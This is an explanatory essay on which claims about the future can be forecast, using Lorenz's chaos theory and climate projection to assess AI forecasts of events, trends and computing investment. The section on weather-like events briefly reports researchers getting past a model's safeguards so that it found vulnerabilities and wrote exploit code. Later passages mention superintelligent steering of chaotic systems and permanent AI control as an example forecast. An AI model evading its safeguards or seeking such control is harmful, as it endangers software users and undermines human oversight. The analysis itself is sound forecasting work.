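# Which claims about the future of advanced AI can be forecast, and which cannot

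## Why can climate be projected when the weather cannot be forecast?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions as different as how much computing hardware companies will buy, what AI systems will be able to do in a given year, when they will match human experts, and whether they will end up in control. Public debate often treats these forecasts as if either all of them were reliable or none were. Meteorology has long had a way to tell such claims apart, because people who study the atmosphere had to work out which facts about its future they could know.

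Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and climate is the statistics of many such states, including averages, ranges, and how often it freezes or floods. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Stockholm on a particular day next July, but that July will almost certainly be warmer there than January, because the sun will be higher and its height follows a known schedule. Projections of global warming over several decades work in a similar way, with greenhouse gases as the cause instead of the sun's height. Small errors ruin a weather forecast within weeks but need not ruin a fifty-year climate projection. The explanation comes largely from work that the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published between 1963 and 1975.

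### A system of three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced a layer of fluid warmed from below to three numbers that change together over time. In the notation of Landers (2026), in *Lorenz63*, a tutorial on the system, the rules are:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. The constants σ and β depend on the fluid and on the shape of the rolls it forms, and ρ measures the strength of the heating. The standard values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always give the same *trajectory*, the sequence of states the system goes through.

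A long trajectory at these settings, such as the one in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, has two lobes. The moving point circles in one lobe for a while, then crosses to the other and later back, never exactly repeating itself. A run that starts far away soon reaches the same two lobes. They make up the system's *attractor*, the set of states the system settles into and keeps moving among, wherever it started.

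Suppose one run starts at x = y = z = 1, and a second starts at the same place except that x is larger by one millionth. At these settings, the gap between neighbouring runs grows on average about 2.5-fold per unit of the model's time. After ten units, the gap between these two is still below a hundredth. After fifteen it is close to one. At around eighteen it is comparable with the distance between the lobes, and from then on the position of one run cannot be used to predict the position of the other.

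If both runs continue for thousands of time units, their averages agree, even though their trajectories diverged long before. In both runs, z averages about 23.5, and x averages close to zero because each run spends about half its time in each lobe. Averages, ranges and frequencies like these, taken over many states or many possible histories, are the system's *statistics*.

Part of the reason is that the equations relate long-run averages to one another, and these relations can be derived without knowing the system's state at any moment. Over a run of length T, the average of dz/dt is the total change in z divided by T. Since z stays within a bounded range, that average shrinks towards zero as T grows, so by the third equation the long-run average of xy must equal β times the average of z. The same step for x², whose rate of change is 2σ(xy − x²), shows that the average of x² equals the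 average of xy. So if z averages 23.5, x² must average about 63, whatever the starting point.

*Chaos* is behaviour under fixed rules in which tiny differences at the start grow until two histories no longer resemble each other. Lorenz proved that a trajectory must be unstable in this way if it stays within bounds, is past its start-up phase and never settles into repetition. Real observations always contain some error, so he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future may well be impossible. He also remarked that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even when the details look haphazard.

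The remaining term is *forcing*, an outside influence that shifts a system's statistics. In the three equations, the forcing is the heating ρ. The centres of the two lobes lie at z = ρ − 1, so increasing ρ from 28 to 35 moves them from z = 27 to z = 34 and raises the average of z. Anyone who knows the new heating can work out the new averages without knowing where any run will be at any moment. Greenhouse gases affect climate in much the same way.

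### How fast an error grows

While an error is small, it grows in proportion to its own size. That gives the law

e(t) = e(0) · exp(λt)

where e(0) is the error at the start, e(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the growth rate, about 0.9 per time unit in Lorenz's system. Solving for t gives the time until the error reaches E, the largest error that the user of the forecast can tolerate:

t = (1/λ) · ln(E / e(0))

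The time over which we can forecast the weather grows with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurement, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, however much harder it was to achieve than the one before.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how small errors grow on a simplified pinball table, to show a limit that would hold even for a superintelligent AI. The table has three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, at least L = 5 cm apart, with no friction and perfectly elastic bounces. If the ball's predicted path is off by a small distance when it reaches a disk, the disk's curvature makes the predicted angle of the surface at the point of impact off by at least that distance divided by R. The bounce doubles this error in angle, so by the next disk the predicted path is off by at least 2L/R, or five, times the original distance.

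An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, in twelve bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk may miss it. The ball may become unpredictable even sooner, because Heninger assumed no error in its starting velocity. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would give about six predictable bounces. Making it ten thousand times more accurate, to within the width of an atom, would only double that number, and quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because setting the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

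A pinball machine can have both predictable and unpredictable parts, and good players beat bad ones by using the predictable parts. Heninger points out that they catch the ball on the flippers, send it up ramps where its path is predictable, and keep it away from the disks as much as they can.

The growth rate λ is an average, and errors grow faster from some starting points than from others. In Lorenz's system, a ring of neighbouring starting points in one region of the attractor may stay close together for a long time, while a ring elsewhere soon spreads over both lobes. Weather services estimate how fast errors will grow from each day's conditions by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points.

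### Why better data add less and less

Although errors in the three equations grow exponentially, a small enough starting error still allows a forecast of any length. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less predictable. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) quotes the central claim of Lorenz's paper, that two nearly identical states become as different as randomly chosen ones within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

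The three equations of 1963 describe one kind of motion at one scale. The atmosphere has low-pressure systems a thousand kilometres across, clouds within them, and eddies within and below the clouds, and all of these affect one another. Errors in a low-pressure system double in about three days, errors in a cloud faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. A better observing network removes the errors at large scales but leaves those at small scales, which grow fastest and then spread to larger scales.

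Palmer illustrates the consequence with an idealised forecast model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halve the size of the boxes, and the newly visible motions have errors that grow, say, twice as fast as those of the smallest motions visible before. The improvement then adds three and a half days instead of another seven. The next halving adds half as much again, and the total after endless halvings is

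7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Even infinitely fine observation would only double the range of the original forecast. Palmer calls this limit the real butterfly effect, after the title of a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

Lorenz later estimated roughly how fast forecast errors grow, in *Climatic Predictability* (1975). Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they produce larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, even if the large-scale observations were perfect. Those errors then double every three days. At that rate, one degree would become ten in about ten days, but growth slows as the forecast becomes little better than a guess. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast more than a few weeks ahead.

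### Where the two-week limit stands

A *predictability limit* is the lead time beyond which a forecast does no better than the long-run statistics. Palmer (2006) expresses the same idea in terms of probability in *Predictability of weather and climate*, where the weather on a future date is predictable if the forecast probabilities differ enough from the usual ones for that place and season. He adds that "enough" may depend on whether the difference would change anyone's decision.

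The familiar two-week figure is slightly older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. More recent estimates they review range from about 15 days in the middle latitudes to more than 20 in the tropics. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, obtained 12 to 13 days from ICON, a physics-based weather model. They counted a forecast as useless once its uncertainty reached a quarter of the maximum, a threshold they call arbitrary. Estimates of the limit therefore differ partly because researchers choose different thresholds.

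Vonich and Hakim's own experiment is a more serious challenge. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that learned to forecast from several decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from a recorded starting state, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases where they fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather, the forecasts kept statistically detectable skill to 33 days and met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days.

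Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the corrections use the weather being forecast. The experiment tests whether any starting state exists from which a model can stay close to the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim argue that no such state should exist if small-scale errors destroyed all skill within two weeks.

But changing the starting state can also compensate for faults in the model. The corrected states cut the four-day error of a second machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, by 21%, against 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself in hindsight. This cut the error over ten days by 76% across 36 dates, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting data. A good fit in hindsight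 is therefore weak evidence that the starting data were at fault. Vonich and Hakim now write that their newer results cast doubt on the earlier reading of 30-day skill as a sign of a longer intrinsic limit.

A further reason for caution is that machine-learning weather models lack the rapid growth of small-scale errors on which the 1969 argument depends. Selz and Craig shrank the starting errors to a thousandth of their present size and compared six such models with ICON. In the highest-resolution ICON run, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold within twelve hours. Some of the machine-learning models showed no rapid growth. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, and in two of them it vanished on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness among four newer models designed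 to produce sets of forecasts, though from a single starting date. The weakness was clear in only one of the four, because the others began with small-scale differences already near their maximum.

These models are still chaotic, but they lack the extra error growth that comes from small scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out fast, small motions. They compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The one-hour version showed fast error growth resembling the butterfly effect, and the period of useful forecasts dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. They argue that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without taking on the errors of the small motions. That helps with forecasting but makes the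 model a doubtful tool for measuring how predictable the atmosphere is.

In 2025, Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. Selz and Craig instead trust the physics-based models on this point. The experiments so far favour Selz and Craig but are not conclusive.

This open question matters little to working forecasters for now, because present-day starting errors are large enough to grow directly at the scale of whole weather systems. In the ICON runs, reducing those errors added lead time at a steady rate until they were about a tenth of their present size. Further reductions added less. But nobody has shown how to find Vonich and Hakim's corrected starting states in real time, so the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather remains a few weeks.

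### Prediction from the start and prediction from the forcing

If the limit on weather forecasts turned out to be four weeks instead of two, a climate projection for 2070 would be just as accurate as it is now. Lorenz explained why in his 1975 paper by separating two questions that a forecaster can ask.

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. Predictability of the first kind concerns the sequence of states that will follow from the present one. Forecasting tomorrow's weather is an example, and so is forecasting whether next winter will be colder than normal. Predictability of the second kind concerns how the statistics would differ if some outside influence were different. His example was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. These statistics do not depend on the order in which individual states occur, so an error in today's observations does not spoil the projection,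 however fast it grows. Two runs of a climate model with slightly different starts will produce different weather on every day of 2070 but can still show similar warming for the decade.

These robust projections are *conditional forecasts*, forecasts of what follows if a stated input or policy holds. As Lorenz noted, a calculation of the effects of doubled carbon dioxide predicts the future only if someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double. He acknowledged that people would rather know what the next century will actually be like, but for lack of skill they might have to settle for knowing how the climate would respond to a given change.

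Seasonal forecasts fall between weather forecasts and climate projections. Some parts of the climate system, especially sea surface temperature, change slowly and make some kinds of weather more likely while they persist. A forecaster who knows the state of the ocean may therefore be able to predict something about the average weather of the coming season, even though forecasts for single days that far ahead are worthless. Lorenz thought that longer averages might be predictable further ahead. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Averaging does not remove the limit on prediction, however, because an irregular series remains irregular after averaging.

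Slow changes also make the effects of forcing harder to study. If one simulated century differs from the next for reasons internal to the system, a single century gives a poor estimate of the long-run statistics. Lorenz concluded that a climate's response to forcing is harder to work out when the climate is easier to predict from its starting state.

### What a projection of statistics needs

Climate scientists can project averages for periods too far ahead to forecast any single day, but only because certain conditions hold, at least roughly. One is that the system stays within bounds. In the fluids Lorenz studied in 1963, once the energy passes a certain level, friction and heat loss remove it faster than the forcing supplies it, so every trajectory ends up trapped in a limited region. This is why the averages computed from his three equations settle down. A quantity that keeps growing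 has no such limits, and its average over the past ten years is a poor guide to the next ten.

Projecting the climate also requires knowing the forcing or openly assuming it. Palmer's 2006 chapter gives two examples of forcing that may not be known in advance: volcanic eruptions, which he says are believed to be unpredictable more than a few days ahead, and future carbon dioxide, which depends on what governments agree to. Lorenz made the general point that an irregular forcing is unpredictable at long range and makes the response unpredictable too. Climate scientists handle the uncertainty about emissions by projecting the climate separately for each of several assumed paths. The uncertainty remains, but readers can see which emissions each projection assumes.

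The model also has to respond to the forcing as the real system does, and matching today's statistics does not guarantee that. Lorenz gave the example of a formula relating the Earth's reflectivity to its temperature, which scientists had fitted to measurements from the present warm period and which might not hold in an ice age. Machine-learning models run a similar risk. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite idealised models, trained on data with some variables missing, that fail to reproduce responses to forcing. Better starting data do not correct such failures, because they come from wrong equations or assumptions, which is called model error.

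Finally, the system must not jump to another attractor. The three equations can have more than one. According to Landers, full chaos sets in only when ρ exceeds about 24.74. When ρ is 20, almost every run settles at one of two steady states, with x at about +7.1 or −7.1. The long-run average of x then depends on where the run began, so it cannot be predicted from the forcing alone. Lorenz called a system transitive if it has a single set of long-run statistics and intransitive if it has two or more. He was most interested in an intermediate case he called almost intransitive, where one set of statistics persists for a very long time and then gives way to another with no obvious outside cause.

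He thought that ice ages and the warm periods between them might be an example, though nobody knew. He wrote that a forecast of no ice age in the next century was almost surely an excellent one, with a bare possibility of being wrong. All the standard weather measurements available to check such a forecast came from a warm period.

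## Does AI development have anything like weather or climate?

Climate scientists can test a model against more than a century of measurements, though all of them come from one warm period. AI forecasters have one short history, in which few years have resembled the year before. The comparison with weather and climate can still help them, but some parts fit much better than others.

### Events that behave like weather

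AI development is most like weather in the individual decisions and accidents that determine who releases which system and when. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

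Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a single report. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, tried weaker models on the same vulnerabilities and reports that many of them did equally well. If Amazon's researchers had tried other prompts that week, or if officials had read the report differently, the models might never have gone offline. A forecaster also could not have looked up how often such orders occur, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called this one unprecedented.

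The general kind of event was easier to foresee. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that companies would take part voluntarily. One commentator argued at the signing that the order would amount to compulsory licensing, and claimed vindication two weeks after the withdrawal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). By then OpenAI had agreed to limit its new model to government-approved customers. Although one correct prediction proves little, a forecaster in early June could reasonably have expected some intervention that year without being able to name the company or the day, much as meteorologists expect Atlantic hurricanes every summer.

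### Averages over companies and technologies

Totals over many actors move more smoothly than the results of any one actor. Suppose forecasts of a single company's yearly AI spending are typically off by 20%. If there are a hundred companies of equal size and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the forecast of total spending is typically off by 2%. With five companies, it is typically off by about 9%. In general, the typical error for the total is s/√n, where s is the typical error for one company and n is the number of companies.

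Real companies do not deviate independently. If the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the typical error of the total becomes

s · √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r at 0.5, that gives about 15% for five companies and 14% for a hundred, so adding companies hardly helps. A few companies do most of the leading work in AI, and they depend on similar chips, the same financial markets and often the same governments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists tighter credit, shortages of computing power, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", when progress stalls. Any of these could hit all the companies at once, and then the errors would not average out.

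The inventor Ray Kurzweil averages over technologies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI, describes his argument that each technology grows fast for a while and then levels off, but new technologies build on old ones, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. This works only if a new technology is ready each time an old one levels off, which a curve drawn through past successes cannot guarantee.

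### A trend is not an attractor

Lorenz's system stays within a limited region, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. A steady trend in AI, such as the growth of computing power, is not confined in this way, so it is a poor match for climate.

A growing quantity has no such limit. Suppose two forecasters agree on today's total computing power, but one expects it to double every twelve months and the other every ten months. Their forecasts will differ by a factor of two after five years and a factor of four after ten, and the gap will keep widening.

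A quantity that falls below its trend line need not return to it. If a disaster destroyed a fifth of the world's AI chips and growth then resumed at its former rate, the total would stay a fifth below the old line indefinitely. It would return to the line only if companies built faster than before.

People who extrapolate a trend can also be wrong about what is growing. As Fisher and Severini recount, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Progress was fast in 2025, but his prediction was wrong.

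### One history instead of many seasons

A climatologist can learn what January is like in Stockholm from past Januaries, because each is roughly another sample from the same set of possibilities. Similarly, in Lorenz's system, the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs at a single late moment. AI forecasters cannot use an average over time this way. The systems, the budgets and the number of people involved changed so much from 2012 to 2026 that those years cannot be treated as fifteen samples of a typical AI year.

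AI development will happen only once, so its statistics must refer to possible histories. A 30% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030 means that AI passes it in 30% of the histories that could follow from the present, as the forecaster understands it. The histories that don't happen exist only in a model or in the forecaster's judgement, so nobody can observe and count them.

Global warming creates a milder version of this problem. Climate averages in 2070 will differ from those of any decade on record, so scientists estimate them from many simulations. Those simulations are based on experimentally tested physical laws that will still hold in 2070, whereas the nearest equivalents in AI are regularities fitted to a few years of data.

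AI forecasters also get less practice than weather forecasters, who learn every day how yesterday's forecast did. Much of the debate about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They describe its arrival as a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. They think the field resembles the early days of climate projection, when the stakes were high and scientists had only a limited understanding of how the system worked.

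Even the statistics over possible histories may be impossible to predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish two forms of chaos that are harder to predict. In one, the statistics drift unpredictably. In the other, they depend on how the system starts, as in the systems Lorenz called intransitive. Nobody has shown whether AI development belongs to either class.

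### Four sources of unpredictability

People often blame chaos when a forecast of AI fails. At least four different things can be responsible, and they call for different remedies.

Chaos in Lorenz's sense requires small differences to grow. Lorenz could check for this by running his equations twice. Nobody can rerun 2026 without the Amazon report, so the growth rate λ has not been measured for AI development, and some disturbances may shrink. The June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, though it left a stricter safety filter and closer cooperation with government testers in place. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for chaos in societies and found the clearest evidence in road traffic. The evidence from financial markets was weaker because chaos there is hard to tell from noise. The paper left historians to debate whether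 a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

Discoveries that nobody has made yet are a separate obstacle to forecasting. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second claim. For example, a forecaster who fully described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2010 would have had to invent it seven years early. Popper supported this second claim by arguing that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

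Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery and much less to its timing or effects. Chipmakers in the 1970s could not have described the factories of the 1990s, but they correctly expected chips to keep improving. Researchers often know what problem a discovery will have to solve and how quickly similar problems were solved in the past. Popper limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge could influence, and he allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. A forecaster can therefore expect better algorithms without knowing what they will be, but this expectation is based on the past rate of discovery, which may change.

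Model error can ruin a forecast even when nothing new happens. For example, a forecaster might extend a measured relationship between computing power and test scores into a range where it no longer holds. Trying several different models might expose the error.

Finally, AI development depends on people's choices. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the US government's approach in June 2026 as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such decisions are hard to predict, though not because they are sensitive to tiny causes, and the difficulty sometimes disappears. Signed contracts for a data centre make a company's plans more predictable, and a clear law would do the same for the government's behaviour. When people have not yet decided, a forecaster can still say what would follow from each option.

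### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI can influence its development because people who make decisions about AI read them, whereas a weather forecast does not affect whether it rains. Social scientists call this feedback reflexivity, and the best-known example comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals.

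Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law turned from an observation into a shared plan. The American semiconductor industry's trade association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate plans years ahead. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies would fall behind if they left the curve. After a disturbance, companies that have slipped will work to catch up, which pulls the trend back toward the curve. This continues only while they keep aiming at the same curve and physics allows them to reach it.

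A published forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for how readers will react. Suppose companies would build 20 data centres plus one more for every two in the forecast. The only forecast that would come true is 40, since 20 + 40/2 = 40.

In other cases, no single published probability can be accurate. Suppose a government will act against some danger only if experts put its chance at 50% or more, and that acting cuts the chance from 80% to 20%. If the experts publish 50% or more, the government acts and the chance falls to 20%, but if they publish anything lower, the chance stays at 80%. They can be right whatever the government does by publishing two conditional forecasts, 80% if it doesn't act and 20% if it does.

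Forecasts about AI can speed up its development or slow it down. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI will transform society makes companies and countries compete to build it first, which may bring it closer. Warnings can have the opposite effect. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned earlier that year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws hackers could exploit.

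Climate projections influence the emissions they depend on, but they don't change how much a given amount of emissions warms the atmosphere. AI forecasts can change what a given investment leads to, because the engineers, investors and officials who determine the outcome also read the forecasts.

### Would a far more intelligent forecaster do better?

Heninger and Johnson argue that some of these limits would remain for any intelligence. Even a superintelligence with arbitrarily great cognitive ability or computing power would have to obey the laws of physics. It could not measure the present perfectly, and in a chaotic system even enormous gains in precision would let it predict only slightly further ahead. It might predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system better than people can, but not the system's exact path. Heninger and Johnson think the same is likely true of some important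 aspects of human behaviour, which would make people harder to manipulate.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, though each further increase in intelligence adds less. It also doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's conclusion that humans with the help of narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

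Critics object that an agent does not need to predict what it can steer or avoid. Commenters on Heninger's pinball essay pointed out that experts who avoid the disks can keep the ball in play for a very long time. Fast reactions can also make up for poor forecasts. Quick and fairly simple control systems hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in place, even though it is extremely chaotic. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter noted that because chaotic systems are sensitive to small influences, an agent that knows such a system's state and rules well enough can steer it with very weak ones.

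Experiments on Lorenz's equations support this. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) sets the heating to 20, where a run may wander chaotically for a while before it settles. The controller keeps the run wandering by making small corrections when z peaks. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) uses small pushes to keep a run in one lobe of the attractor at the standard settings. A controller that plans further ahead needs smaller pushes, because the chaos amplifies them.

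Steering real weather is much harder. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies the same approach to a simulated tropical cyclone, apparently for the first time, after earlier work on toy models. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) concludes that a controller cannot keep the weather on one path chosen in advance and must keep switching to new targets.

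All such control also requires continuing access to the system. According to AI Impacts, corrections must arrive faster than the errors grow and be of the same kind as the disturbances. One LessWrong commenter added that a controller can no longer steer a chaotic system after losing contact with it, and that other agents with quicker feedback can undo a small push.

The critics are right that a limit on prediction does not by itself limit what a superintelligence could achieve. But their replies do not remove that limit for a forecaster that only observes events without influencing them. Such a forecaster's main advantage over humans would probably come from correcting model error. It might also make some discoveries before anyone else, though by Popper's argument it could not foresee its own later discoveries.

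### How far to trust the available signals

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals people use to judge when AGI might arrive. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human authors directed and checked the work. In the table, "scaling laws" are measured relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
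| Trends in computing power | High | Capability needs more than computing power |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Direction in which expected dates for AGI have moved | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked are not representative |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | The relations may break if designs or training methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and high sensitivity to assumptions |
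| Effects on the economy | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict dates. Independence is doubtful in one case, the shift of surveys, prediction markets and models towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. As with spending by companies that depend on the same markets, agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

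The gap between the high rating for computing power and the low rating for specific dates is a reason to judge forecasts by the kind of claim they make. Five kinds are common in debates about AI:

- An event is a single occurrence, such as the order of 12 June 2026.
- A trend is the movement of a total or an average over time, such as yearly spending on AI chips.
- A threshold date is the date at which a quantity first passes a stated level, for example when AI systems first match human experts on some test.
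- An end state is a condition that, once entered, is not left. Permanent AI control over humanity would be one.
- A conditional forecast, like a climate projection, starts from a stated assumption, such as a doubling of investment.

Many forecasts combine several kinds of claims. For example, the prediction that AI will take permanent control by 2035 includes both an end state and a date, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other.

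## How far ahead can computing power and investment be forecast?

If any long-range forecasts about AI are reliable, forecasts of computing power and investment should be. Sarma and colleagues trust trends in computing power because these follow from the economics of hardware, and trends in investment because investors have their own money at stake. Forecasters can also check both against chip sales and company accounts every quarter, which gives them far more practice than anyone gets at predicting AGI.

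### The current growth rates

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, tracks most of the rates in the table below. The first four come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much improvements in algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance.

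| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | 5 months | 3,100× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months | 525× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 20 months | 7× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× to 6× | 5 to 8 months | 240× to 7,800× |

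Each year, companies spend 3.5 times as much on training, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing. Together these multiply training compute by 5.2 a year, which is close to the measured growth. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, counted in doublings, so forecasting training compute depends mostly on forecasting budgets.

Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary the most because nobody can measure those gains directly. Analysts infer them by comparing the training compute of models that perform equally well, but the leading companies usually keep their compute figures secret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another analysis, by Epoch AI, puts the gain at about sixfold.

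### Multiplying the factors

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company can get as much from its existing chips as it would have got from three times as many. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, multiply three yearly growth factors:

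1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (dollars invested) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10, which would mean ten-billion-fold growth in ten years. The unrounded figure would give more than three times as much.

Genewein and colleagues think the first factor is perhaps the least uncertain, since it has held at about 1.5 for six decades. For chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year. After five years, growth at the top of that interval gives a result 2.7 times as large as growth at the bottom. The factor for algorithms is the least well known. After five years, sixfold annual growth gives a result 32 times as large as threefold annual growth.

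The investment factor of 2.5 is an average over the past decade, and growth has since slowed. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips grew about 1.8-fold a year after inflation, from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Because the chips also improved, the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by three to six to account for better algorithms gives growth in effective compute of 7.5- to 15-fold a year across the industry, a range that includes the DeepMind figure.

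Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which they probably aren't, because many new algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In the example, the design gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small training run and a fourfold gain in one 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some of the gains from algorithms would stop too.

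Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, halving research compute cuts the pace by 27%. A slump in investment would therefore slow algorithms as well as hardware, and a forecaster who missed the slump would overestimate progress in both.

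### Why totals are steadier than their parts

Sales of one type of AI chip can rise or fall abruptly without much effect on the total. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier export rules. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on the H20 fell from $4.4 billion at the start of that year to $0.2 billion by the third quarter. Total spending on AI chips still rose from $42 billion to $51 billion, because companies bought more of other chips. Sudden growth in one type of chip also averages out. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of the TPU chips that Broadcom ships doubled in a single quarter of 2026, while sales across the industry take about three quarters to double.

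Long construction times make the total even more predictable. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies must commit money well before they can use the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases and power contracts for future capacity. A forecaster can learn much about capacity in 2028 from the sites already under construction.

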